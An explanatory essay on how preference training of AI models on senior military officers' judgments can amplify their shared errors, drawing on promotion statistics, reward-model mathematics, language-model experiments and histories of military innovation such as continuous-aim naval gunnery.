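Later work complicates the finding but does not overturn it. Spain, Lin and Young (2020), in *Early predictors of successful military careers among West Point cadets*, studied 5,505 graduates from 13 classes. Cadets' military grades predicted early promotion and battalion command far better than cognitive ability or academic grades did. This study shares a lead author and probably many of the same officers with the earlier study, so it is not an independent replication. RAND's *United States Service Academy Admissions* found that an applicant's rank in high school helped predict later promotion, which fits poorly with a general Army prejudice against good students. Spain (2024), in *Keeping the "Best and Brightest" Junior Officers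 in the U.S. Military*, reports that West Point graduates who were both high performers and bright were more likely than their average peers to stay long enough to become majors.

The Army has also changed how it picks battalion commanders. In the summer of 2019 it piloted the Command Assessment Program on 27 infantry and armor officers, according to another War on the Rocks article. So results from the older boards may overstate any bias among the commanders the Army selects now.

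### Why able officers who think alone can share an error

An army cannot easily hire a colonel from outside. Its officers enter at the bottom, and each generation of seniors comes from those the previous generation rated highly. The effect of a modest preference for like-minded officers can build up over several promotions.

Suppose 1,000 captains are equally able, and half of them believe in crossing rivers at a single site. Evaluators somewhat prefer officers who plan as they would themselves, so each of the three boards on the way to colonel promotes 60 percent of the believers and 40 percent of the doubters. After three boards, 108 believers and 32 doubters remain. Believers are now 77 percent, although nobody has changed their mind and no board has asked about river crossings. If single sites are a mistake, most of a panel drawn from these colonels will be wrong, even if each one rates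 the plans alone and honestly. Jensen's proposal to train only on "the upper half" of the profession could have the same effect as a fourth board. If instructors graded the way the boards promoted, the believers' share would rise to about 84 percent.

Officers can also come to share a belief because they had similar early assignments or mentors. Gerras and Wong argue that an officer's first assignment has an especially lasting influence, and that early success there strengthens it. They give the example of officers who spent their early years fighting a mock Soviet-style army in the California desert and later hesitated to give up heavy forces for lighter ones. Lyle and Smith (2013), in *The Effect of High Performing Mentors on Junior Officer Promotion*, found that junior officers who had served under high performers were more likely to earn early promotion, and that the effect grew with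 time spent together. The mentors may have been passing on real skill, but their protégés could have picked up their mistaken beliefs too.

Even partly shared errors greatly reduce the value of a large panel. In the earlier crossing example, averaging 144 independent estimates cut the typical error from 12 points to 1. If the errors instead correlate at 0.3, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average typically misses by 6 to 7 points. Three officers with unrelated errors would do about as well, and adding another thousand colonels to the panel would hardly reduce the error.

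Changing who sits on a promotion board can let an unusual officer through. H. R. McMaster had led a regiment in Iraq whose methods were widely praised, and had written a book blaming military leaders for their part in the Vietnam War. Boards twice passed him over for brigadier general. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Problem With Personnel Reform*, accounts from the time suggest that he was promoted only because the Army brought General David Petraeus back from Iraq to chair the 2008 board. One case can't show how often boards reject such officers, and those who were never promoted are harder to count.

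### When seniors are the right teachers

An army choosing raters should first consider the task. If officers have done it many times and learned the results soon afterward, the most experienced people are probably the best teachers available, and for some tasks those people will be sergeants. If the task is new, or has only been practiced in exercises with misleading rules, seniority is weak evidence of accuracy, and agreement among seniors may mostly reflect how the institution chose them.

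A record of checked judgments is also a better qualification than rank. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his later forecasting research suggested it was possible to spot and cultivate talent. An army could have would-be raters predict the results of upcoming exercises and recruit those who do well.

Raters could also hold what Klein calls a premortem before choosing between plans, in which they imagine that a plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. The exercise can bring out doubts that officers have kept to themselves, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that none of them has considered.

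Even a well-chosen colonel will be skilled at only some parts of a river crossing. After twenty years of moving brigades, he can probably tell whether the trucks will clear the approach road before dawn, but he may have learned nothing about how long a bridge lasts once drones have found it. Engineers training an AI on his judgment would learn more by asking him about the road and the bridge separately than by asking which whole plan he prefers, and they could then train only on his answers about the road.

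## What does the training do with raters' shared errors and disagreements?

Training removes much of the error that varies between raters but keeps the error they share. It also magnifies majorities, so if most colonels prefer one plan and the rest another, standard preference training can produce a model that writes the majority's plan almost every time. Both happen because training follows the general tendency in the raters' picks and drops departures from it. This improves the model when the departures are slips, but makes it worse when they are the only correct picks in the data.

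### Why a copy can beat the expert

Psychologists built simple models of experts' judgment long before language models existed. In one study, 43 bank loan officers read five pieces of information about each of 60 large companies and predicted which had gone bankrupt. From predictions like these, a researcher can work out how much weight an officer gives each piece of information, then use a formula with those weights in the officer's place, a method psychologists call bootstrapping.

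A formula copied from an expert's judgments can beat the expert because it is more consistent, as in Goldberg's study of clinicians. To check how general that result is, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. It measured accuracy as the correlation between judgment and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The judges averaged 0.55, and the formulas copied from them averaged 0.64.

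In the same data, the gain comes from consistency. A judge's accuracy is roughly the product of three numbers: how predictable the outcome is from the available information (0.79 on average), how closely the judge's weights match the right ones (0.81), and how consistently the judge applies those weights (0.80). A formula that copies a judge raises consistency to 1 and changes nothing else, so its accuracy is about 0.79 × 0.81, or 0.64. With the right weights, it would reach 0.79. Copying the judges therefore recovered 0.09 of a possible 0.24, and most of the avoidable error remained.

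A shared error is usually in how much weight the raters give each factor, so a model trained on their judgments reproduces it. For example, a formula fitted to the picks of a colonel who gives drones too little weight will underweight them every time, whereas the colonel might occasionally break his own rule, perhaps after reading a report from the front, and pick the better plan.

These averages probably overstate the formulas' advantage, because a formula does better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found a smaller gain when they left out studies that gave judges feedback as they went along, which people seldom get at work. By their count, the formulas did better in 42 of 52 tasks from 35 studies, although several of those gains round to zero. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. It was 0.03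 for experts, with a margin of error that includes zero, and 0.12 for novices.

Experts may gain less from bootstrapping because their judgments have less noise to remove. Karelaia and Hogarth found that, on comparable tasks, experts applied their weights more consistently than novices but were no more accurate overall. However, when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the tasks for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain rose to 0.23, and experts gained more than novices (0.22 against 0.17). Bootstrapping usually helps, but how much it would help with someone as practised as a colonel is uncertain.

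A copy can also lose useful parts of a judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the part the formula missed was more closely related to the outcome in tasks with experts than in tasks with novices. The experts were presumably using information that the researchers had left out, or combining information in ways that a list of weights can't express. A language model reads the whole plan, so it may capture more of a colonel's unease about an approach road than a formula with five weights would, but it may equally capture more of his prejudices.

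### What averaging leaves behind

Preference training usually combines many raters' judgments, so it averages out differences between people as well as each person's lapses. Suppose colonels estimate how many minutes engineers need to bridge a river. They share a tendency to guess 10 minutes too low, because they have only seen it done in daylight and not under fire. Their individual estimates also vary around that shared error with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The average squared error of a single estimate is the square of the shared error plus the square of the standard deviation. Averaging the estimates of n colonels divides the second term by n and leaves the first unchanged.

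| Colonels averaged | Shared part | Scatter | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 22.4 |
| 25 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.4 | 100.4 | 10.0 |

The first 25 colonels cut the typical error in half. The next 975 take off less than a minute.

### Models that outdo all their teachers

Recent experiments with language models show the benefits of averaging under ideal conditions. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who wrote about it. Each expert had the right answer for 20 percent of the facts and a random wrong answer for the rest. The researchers then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The researchers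 use the term "transcendence" for a model outperforming every expert it learned from.

A majority vote works because the experts who are wrong split their votes among different answers. Suppose 20 of the 100 experts know the capital of an invented country, and the other 80 spread their guesses evenly over 40 wrong cities. Each wrong city gets two votes, so the right one wins with 20. But if 25 of the 80 share a false belief about the capital, their city wins with 25 votes, even though just as many experts know the answer as before. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often have the same misconceptions about it, so a majority vote can't be relied on to beat the best expert.

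Raters' errors do more damage in preference comparisons than in this experiment, because there are only two answers and all the mistaken raters choose the same one. If 101 officers each have an independent 60 percent chance of picking the better of two plans, their majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, but if each has a 40 percent chance, it will be wrong about 98 percent of the time. The majority view of a panel of colonels is therefore reliable only if they are right more often than not on the question at hand, which they won't be if their orthodoxy on it is false.

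Abreu and colleagues found another way for a model to surpass its teachers. In this setup, the experts knew just 1 or 10 percent of the facts but wrote more often about subjects they knew. The model could still become highly accurate if there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. An army could copy this arrangement by having gunners rate fire plans and logisticians rate supply plans. It would help less with a subject nobody on the panel knows, such as how long a bridge survives once drones have found it.

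In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small chess models on human games from the website Lichess. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached a rating of around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably because weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

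The chess model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because the players' choices were less varied, and moves in common positions did become more uniform as the rating ceiling rose. If they are right, training on a more select group may leave less noise for the model to remove, and the remaining errors may be shared across the group. Jensen's proposal to learn only from the upper half of the profession could have the same drawback. But the chess result is only suggestive, because varied moves don't necessarily mean independent errors, and a limit on how well such a small model can play from a bare list of moves might produce the same pattern.

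Both experiments relied on a low temperature, a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer more often. At the normal temperature, a model that has perfectly copied a mixed group of players makes good and bad moves in the same proportions as the group, and Zhang and colleagues proved that it can't do better on average than the group's best player. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most popular move, which amounts to taking a majority vote. They caution that this only removes errors and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions its teachers couldn't. A model trained this way might avoid the colonels' individual blunders, but there would be no reason to expect it to think of going around the river.

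### How a 60 percent majority becomes 98 percent

Preference training can build a similar majority vote into the model itself. The calculation begins with the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for turning picks into scores. It assumes that every answer has a score, written r, and that the probability p of a rater picking Plan A over Plan B depends only on the difference between their scores:

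p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, p is 50 percent. A lead of 1 point makes it 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points makes it 88 percent. Engineers know the picks and need the scores, so they use the formula in reverse:

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

If 60 of 100 colonels pick Plan A over Plan B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A reward model that fits the picks perfectly scores Plan A higher by the natural logarithm of those odds, which is about 0.41 points.

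The next stage trains the language model to earn a high average score while limiting its drift from the reference model. Suppose it can write only these two plans. Let q be the chance that the trained model writes Plan A and q₀ the chance that the reference model does. Training then tries to maximize

q × r(A) + (1 − q) × r(B) − β × [q × log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

The first two terms are the average score. The expression in square brackets measures the drift and equals zero when q and q₀ are the same. At the best value of q, a tiny change in q no longer improves the total, so the derivative is zero. This gives

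log(q/(1 − q)) = log(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

Replacing the difference in scores with log(p/(1 − p)) and removing the logarithms gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

The trained model's odds of writing Plan A equal the raters' odds, raised to the power 1/β, times the reference model's odds. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result and shows that it also holds for direct preference optimization. The paper reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

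With β at 0.1, the colonels' odds of 1.5 become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the reference model was equally likely to write either plan, the trained model writes Plan A about 98 percent of the time. The table shows the result for other majorities and penalty strengths, assuming the same reference model.

| Raters who prefer Plan A | Model writes A at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
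|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, a view that 20 percent of raters hold appears in about one in a million answers.

This can compound the effect of selection. In the earlier promotion example, the captains were evenly split, but after three promotion boards, 108 of the remaining officers, now colonels, believed in single-site crossings and 32 doubted them. If each colonel picked according to his belief, the raters' odds would be about 3.4 to 1, and at β = 0.1 the trained model would write the doubters' plan about once in 190,000 requests. If the original captains had been the raters, their picks would have split evenly and training would have left the reference model's odds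 unchanged.

### Why real training may fall short of the formula

These percentages describe the best possible solution to the training problem, but developers stop training before reaching it, and the reward model never fits the picks perfectly. The reward model also scores thousands of plans using patterns it has found across all of them, so a 60–40 split on one pair doesn't translate exactly into a lead of 0.41. The effective β can also differ from the stated one, since doubling all the reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β.

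Models' outputs do become less varied, though usually by less than the formula implies. Slocum and colleagues took a model that had undergone standard preference training and asked it for 100 very short stories about a doctor and a close relative. It frequently gave the doctor the same name. Another model's confidence on multiple-choice tests matched its accuracy less closely after preference training.

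Some loss of variety is useful. The colonels' 60–40 split could mean that 60 of them always prefer Plan A and 40 always prefer Plan B, or that all 100 slightly prefer Plan A but each picks Plan B four times in ten through haste or fatigue. In the second case, a model that writes Plan A 98 percent of the time represents the colonels better than one that copies their lapses. Slocum and colleagues make the same point about a public preference dataset in which raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons. Researchers think much of that disagreement is random, so giving extra weight to the majority reduces the noise.

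They also tested when variety helps by giving models up to 128 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. Models with standard preference training did best on the easy and medium problems. On the hard ones, models whose training had preserved more variety overtook them as the number of attempts grew, because a popular method that fails once will probably fail again. River crossings against a new kind of enemy are probably closer to the hard problems. However, a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, while a staff that asked for 128 crossing plans would still need some way to recognize the good one.

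The colonels' picks could total 60 for Plan A and 40 for Plan B whether the colonels are divided or merely inconsistent. Raheja and Pochhi report a stronger result: when raters differ in what they value, pairwise picks alone can't show how many raters hold each view, but rankings of three or more answers can. With less effort, an army could show each officer a few of the same pairs twice, some weeks apart, to see whether officers reverse their own picks, which would indicate noise, or stick to opposite ones, which would indicate a real division. The engineers could then decide which disagreements the model should preserve.

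*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) offers only weak evidence for its claim that a single reward model neglects minorities. Its small simulation had 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A reward model trained on all of them agreed with the best-served group's picks 56 percent of the time and the worst-served group's 40 percent. The groups were equal in size, so size can't explain this gap. The model's overall agreement was only 47 percent, worse than a coin toss, which suggests it learned very little about anyone's preferences.

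### How a shared error becomes part of the score

Raters can make the same error without sharing a belief. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could shift what raters reward. If the conditions persistently push raters the same way, averaging their picks doesn't remove the shift, even when no rater influences another. The reward model is fitted to the average pick, so it scores responses favored because of the shift as though they were better.

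If colonels rate plans after a full day of teaching, when they are tired and tend to prefer whichever plan is easier to read, the model would learn to write plans that are easy to read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this mechanism as a hypothesis and propose ways to test for it, but did not measure it. Most public evidence of strain among raters comes from people who screen disturbing content, which is very different work from comparing plans.

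The part of their argument that applies to the colonels doesn't depend on stress. The reward model gives higher scores to answers with any feature reliably found in the answers raters pick, including a false belief about where to cross.

Later training can then make the error worse. Raheja and Pochhi explain that as a model moves further from the reference model, its scores keep rising, but the real quality of its answers peaks and then falls. If the colonels slightly overrate concentrated air defence, for example, the model may learn to produce plans with more of it than any colonel ever saw or would have approved. A larger penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this, but it also limits how much the model learns from the colonels' real skill.

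### When the losing view becomes hard to recover

An army might accept a model that normally recommends the majority's plan, as long as officers could ask it for the alternative. Experiments from October 2026 suggest that heavy training can also weaken the model's ability to provide that alternative. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to defend your view or defer to a team leader's experience when you disagree. The questions covered six contrasts in values, including individual against group and planning against flexibility.

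For each contrast, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards one side and another copy towards the other. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They then tested the copies on new questions, including questions about work and family, two subjects they had left out of the training. Copies trained directly on the favoured answers soon chose the trained side almost every time, even if the original model had leaned the other way.

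The researchers then told the copies to answer from the opposing point of view. The original models could do this well, but as training continued, the copies increasingly gave the answer of the side they were trained on, despite the instruction. Preference training had the same effect, and the effect was stronger when the penalty for drift was weaker.

In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer belonged to the opposing view. Much less often, it could still identify the answer but refused to give it. If an officer asked such a model to play devil's advocate, it might therefore present the orthodox plan as the dissenting one, and an inexperienced officer might not notice.

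The damage was partly reversible. Dierking and colleagues took the most heavily trained copies of Llama, which had almost completely lost the ability to give the opposing answer on request, and briefly trained them to match answers to viewpoints. Their success rate rose from near zero to more than 90 percent, while their normal answers mostly stayed on the trained side. Some of the improvement may have come from similar wording in the exercises and the test. The copies also lost the ability later when they wrote in their own words than when they chose between set answers, so a model that writes plans may keep it for longer.

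The main experiments rewarded one side on every training question, so they are more informative about an orthodoxy that nearly every colonel shares than about a question that divides the colonels 60 to 40. The questions also concerned values, on which neither side was wrong. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model would lose a factual belief, such as how quickly drones find a bridge, in the same way, but engineers could test that with the same method.

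### What pretraining decides before anyone picks

A language model brings leanings from pretraining, its earlier training on an enormous amount of text, and the formula represents them as the reference model's odds. Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to write Plan B as Plan A. With β at 0.1, a 60 percent majority for Plan A multiplies Plan A's odds by 58, so the trained model still writes Plan B almost two times in three. An 80 percent majority multiplies them by about a million, so the trained model almost always writes Plan A. Pretraining can therefore outweigh a narrow majority but offers little protection against a strong orthodoxy, at least when the penalty is this weak.

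Leanings also enter through the reward model, which developers usually also build from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and recorded how highly each reward model scored every possible word. The Llama-based models tended to favour words about personal achievement and independence more than the Gemma-based ones, which favoured words about relationships. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

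To test whether more comparisons would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own small reward models on identical data. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early on, but closing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. A version based on a third model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Collecting that many would require 400 officers to judge 250 pairs of plans each. Christian and colleagues tested mostly one-word answers, so their results don't show that a leaning towards "Freedom" would change how a model plans a river crossing. They do show that two armies could collect identical comparisons from their colonels and still end up with different reward models if they started with different base models.

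Targeted training can change a model much faster. Dierking and colleagues reversed a model's normal answer with only 219 to 254 training questions for each contrast in values. The comparison isn't exact, because one experiment trained reward models on general-purpose picks and the other trained language models directly on a single issue. Even so, it suggests that colonels would have the most influence on questions they judge repeatedly, such as where to cross a river. On questions they rarely judge, the model would probably keep the leanings it got from the text it was first trained on, and an observer could easily mistake those for the colonels' views.

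None of the experiments described here compared two copies of the same pretrained model, one trained on the judgments of an institution's senior insiders and the other on those of a broader group. That comparison would show how much the choice of raters matters. The chess models come closest, since they differed mainly in the maximum strength of the players they learned from.

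## Why do militaries fail to innovate?

Militaries often fail to innovate because they can rarely prove in peacetime that a new way of fighting works, and the officers who decide whether to adopt it have usually built their careers on the old one. Some scholars think civilians have to force change on senior officers, while others think change depends on senior officers who sponsor it. If senior officers usually block good ideas, a model trained on their judgment will learn to reject those ideas too. If some senior officers usually sponsor good ideas, what the model learns depends largely on whether those sponsors are among the raters and how many of their colleagues agree.

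The strategist Luttwak, in *Reinventing Military Innovation*, compares armed forces with companies. A company that innovates too little loses customers, and one that spends too much on new ideas loses profits. An army at peace gets neither warning, so its leaders must choose between ideas by judgment alone. Luttwak adds that armed forces fiercely protect their existing structures and try to keep out or delay technologies that would change them.

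### Are senior officers the obstacle or the route?

*Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) describes four schools of thought, following Adam Grissom's influential 2006 review. The schools explain innovation by civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture.

Barry Posen founded the civil-military school with *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). He argued that military organizations resist change because it brings uncertainty and because officers who have mastered one way of fighting may lose standing under another. Civilian leaders step in when a foreign threat alarms them, but they don't know enough to write doctrine themselves. According to a 2025 survey in *Small Wars Journal*, they therefore rely on mavericks, officers who agree that change is necessary and can work out the details.

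Posen's best case is the air defence of Britain. In the 1930s the leaders of the Royal Air Force put most of their faith in bombers. Late in 1937 a civilian minister, Thomas Inskip, pressed them to give priority to fighters, and those fighters, guided by radar, won the Battle of Britain in 1940. The maverick in this case was Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, an air marshal who had spent years on the RAF's governing council, in charge of research. So at least one very senior officer already held the better view, and the civilians helped by backing him against his colleagues.

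Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that senior officers drive peacetime innovation. Innovation begins when respected senior officers see that the security environment has changed and develop a "new theory of victory", an account of how the next war will be won. They turn this theory into tasks that units can practise, then open a path to promotion for younger officers who master them. Without such a path, an ambitious lieutenant will avoid the new specialty however promising it looks. The change takes as long as the younger officers need to reach high rank, which may be twenty years. Rosen gave civilian leaders little credit for innovation, and he found that tight budgets did not make it harder.

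Posen's theory predicts that nearly all the senior raters on a panel will pick the familiar plan, so a model trained on their choices will have almost no dissent to learn from. Rosen's predicts that the panel will split, with a few respected officers picking the new plan.

But Rosen's sponsors succeed because they run a bureau, a school or a promotion list, and can protect a new idea while most of their colleagues still doubt it. Preference training gives them no such advantage, because each sponsor's pick counts the same as anyone else's, and a weak penalty then magnifies the majority's preference. A model could therefore behave like Posen's seniors even in an army that innovates the way Rosen describes.

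Rivalry between services can also produce change. Services compete for money and missions, and a new weapon or organization can win both. In the 1950s the US Navy developed Polaris, a nuclear missile that submarines could launch from under water, which gave it a large part in a mission the Air Force had dominated. The Army, which was losing money to the Air Force, rebuilt its divisions around five battle groups intended for a nuclear battlefield. Griffin traces this school of thought to Andrew Bacevich's history of those "pentomic" divisions. The Army gave them up within a few years, so rivalry can evidently also push a service into a bad idea. Because services compete, a model trained only on one service's officers would learn that service's side of the argument.

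The cultural school comes closest to describing an orthodoxy. Elizabeth Kier studied how the French army prepared between the world wars for slow, tightly controlled, defensive fighting. French politicians had cut conscripts' service to one year because they feared that a professional army might threaten the republic. The army's officers believed that one-year conscripts could defend a position but not attack, so they saw a defensive doctrine as the only sensible one. Kier argued that this belief came from the army's culture, since officers elsewhere thought short-service soldiers could attack. Politicians had intervened, as Posen recommends, but the doctrine became more rigid.

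Dima Adamsky compared how three countries responded to precision weapons and new sensors in the late twentieth century. Soviet theorists described the coming change in warfare before their own forces had most of the technology. The Americans built much of the technology first and worked out its implications later, and the Israelis used it in combat before developing a theory of it. Adamsky attributed the differences to culture. If he is right, colonels in two armies could choose differently between the same two plans for a new sensor, and the armies would then train their models on different choices.

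Culture also makes it harder to fix the panel by adding captains. Posen's seniors have a personal stake in the old method that their juniors may not share, but a belief that officers absorb from their first day in uniform will be common at every rank. Culture can still change, and Griffin describes work in which Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff identify three causes: leaders who set out to reshape it, an external shock, and imitation of other armed forces.

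Grissom pointed out that all four schools mostly explain change from the top down. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then gave scholars many examples of change from below. Griffin cites Nina Kollars's study of gun trucks, cargo trucks that soldiers fitted with armour and weapons. The soldiers solved the immediate problem through informal networks, but this didn't necessarily lead to lasting change in the army. Sergio Catignani found that good improvisation by British units in Afghanistan may even have reduced the pressure on the institution to learn. If so, the people who know most about a new kind of fighting may be sergeants who will never rate a plan, while the colonels who rate plans see a problem that seems already solved.

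Recent surveys still start from Posen and Rosen but disagree about what Rosen said. The 2025 survey calls his theory "interservice", although the theory concerns rivalry within a service. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* calls the theory "bottom-up", although the key figures in it are senior officers. Scholars also have not agreed on a definition of military innovation, so it is hard to count how often each explanation fits.

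### When resistance is right

Kendrick Kuo, a scholar at the US Naval War College, argues in his dissertation, *Military Magic*, and in a 2022 article in *International Security* that innovation can leave a force worse at fighting. A new capability takes money, people and training time from old ones, so it helps only if it adds more fighting power than the force gives up. Superiors who resist a new capability may therefore be right, even though theories of innovation can make them look stubborn and reformers far-sighted.

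Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that harmful innovation is most likely when a service's commitments are growing and its resources are shrinking. In Kuo's account, officers under this pressure begin to doubt that their service can do its job, so they listen to radical proposals that promise to do much more with much less. They interpret thin evidence generously because they need the proposal to work. Then they hurry to cut the old capability before trials have shown that the new one can replace it. When only one of these conditions changes, the pressure is milder, and a service has more time for exercises and criticism.

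Kuo's main example is the British army's use of tanks. Since the 1980s historians have found that the interwar army favoured mechanization. For decades before that, most histories had followed the writer Basil Liddell Hart, who blamed conservative generals for suppressing a few tank enthusiasts. Tuck (2023) describes how the army set up an Experimental Mechanized Force, ran inventive exercises and wrote a forward-looking doctrine. In 1941 it sent armoured brigades made up almost entirely of tanks into the North African desert, expecting them to fight with little help from infantry or artillery, and they did badly. The Germans had fitted tanks into older methods, so that tanks, infantry and artillery fought together.

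If Kuo is right, a model trained on British generals' choices in the late 1930s might have told a brigade commander to leave most of his infantry behind. The generals' mistake would have been to accept a fashionable new idea, and the officers with the sounder view would have seemed old-fashioned. Engineers who assumed that dissenters are usually ahead of their time would have looked for them among the wrong officers.

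Kuo's evidence is narrower than his claim. He treats only the British side of the tank comparison as a direct test, and the British army in the desert had other problems, including unreliable tanks. His dissertation adds two more comparisons, one of American preparations for strategic bombing before the Korean War and one of the pentomic divisions. Three comparisons can establish that innovation sometimes does harm, but they are too few to show how often it does.

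They are enough to support Kuo's more limited point that the people who resist innovation, whom he calls "maintainers", can be a healthy check because their objections force reformers to produce evidence. He notes that in peacetime reformers can usually answer any objection, for example by saying that the trial unit was too small to represent the real thing. Leaving maintainers off a panel would be as risky as leaving off reformers.

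Senior American officers may currently be too enthusiastic about new technology. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, attributes overoptimism in the US military partly to a "can-do" culture and to stories that credit past victories to technology. Competition between services adds to it, as do program managers who overstate a project's likely results to get it funded. A model trained on such officers' choices might recommend unproven drones to every brigade, which would be the same kind of shared error as loyalty to an obsolete gun.

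Waiting may also do less harm than reformers fear. The Signal (2025) describes a book by Matthew Tattar of the Naval War College, who argues that armed forces copy and counter new technology so quickly that being first brings only a brief advantage. Both sides in Ukraine now have drones, for instance. An article in War on the Rocks lists lost effectiveness first among five major drawbacks of innovating. Tuck thinks most wars are a race to correct the mistaken assumptions each side started with, so flexibility matters more than how much a military changes beforehand. On that view, an army that trains a model on its colonels' choices should care more about how fast it can retrain the model once war begins than about whether those choices are modern.

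### A thought experiment on naval gunfire

We can ask what a model trained on senior judgment would have advised at the time in two cases from the US Navy. This is only a thought experiment with invented vote shares, and the answers depend on which officers would have done the rating.

The first case is naval gunnery around 1900. In the 1890s, a gunner set his gun at a fixed elevation, waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target, and fired slightly early to allow for his reaction time. Morison (1950), best known as "Gunfire at Sea", reports that American ships in the Spanish–American War fired 9,500 shots, of which only 121 hit, or about 1 in 80.

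In 1898 Percy Scott, a captain in the British navy, noticed on a rough day that one of his gunners was shooting much better than the rest. The man was unconsciously turning his elevating wheel back and forth to follow the target as the ship rolled. Scott changed the gears on all his guns so that every gunner could do the same. He also mounted the telescopic sights so that recoil no longer drove them into the gunner's eye, and had his crews practise daily on a small moving target.

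William Sims, an American lieutenant, met Scott on the China Station in 1900. Sims tried the method on his own ship, and over two years he sent Washington 13 long reports with data from both navies. Officials filed the first reports without replying. Sims then deliberately used shocking language and sent copies to other officers, which forced an answer. The chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's guns, replied that American equipment was as good as the British, so any fault must lie with the gunners and the officers who trained them. He also said experiments had shown that continuous aim was impossible.

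The Bureau ran its test on solid ground at the Washington Navy Yard, where five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not move it fast enough to make up for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. At sea, a heavy gun's inertia tends to keep it steady while the ship rolls beneath it, so the gunner needs much less force. Gunners on Scott's ships and some American ones were already doing what the Bureau had ruled out.

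Officials then called Sims an egotist and a falsifier of evidence. He wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and put him in charge of target practice for the next six years. In 1899, five American ships had each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit it twice in total, both times on the sails. Six years later, one gunner hit a 75-by-25-foot target 15 times in one minute at the same range. Morison puts the gain in accuracy at about 3,000 percent in six years, while an article from the U.S. Naval Institute puts it at over 1,000 percent for some ships.

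In this case a lieutenant held the better view, and it was on record in the Bureau's files. U.S. Naval Institute's *Gunnery and Turret Design* (1921) credits several officers on his station with helping him alter sights and buy telescopes, but also mentions much opposition from other officers. Bradley Fiske, another American naval officer, had already fitted a telescopic sight to a ship in 1892 and sketched something like continuous aim, but his commanding officer dismissed the sight as useless.

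Suppose the Navy had owned a language model in 1901, and senior officers from the Bureau had trained it by choosing between pairs of its answers. A ship's captain asks how to improve his gunnery. One answer is to drill his gunners harder with the existing equipment, and the other is to change the gears and keep the guns on the target as the ship rolls. The raters designed the existing equipment and believe they have proved the second answer impossible, so perhaps 90 in 100 pick the first. If the penalty strength is 0.1 and the reference model was equally likely to write either answer, the formula for a fully trained model gives the second answer a probability of about one in 3.5 billion.

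Including Sims's reports in the model's reading would have made little difference, because training would still have led it to favor the Bureau's calculation over his figures. A rater comparing one of his insulting reports with a sober official memo might also have marked the report down for its tone without checking the arithmetic in either.

The quick feedback that should have made gunnery a safe subject for senior raters reached the gunners at sea, but not the officials in Washington who judged continuous aim. Victory over Spain had also made the old method look good enough. In 1901, the people qualified to judge continuous aim were those who had tried it on a rolling ship. A few lieutenants had, as had Scott, a captain, but the Bureau's chief apparently had not. Neither rank nor youth would have been a sound basis for choosing raters.

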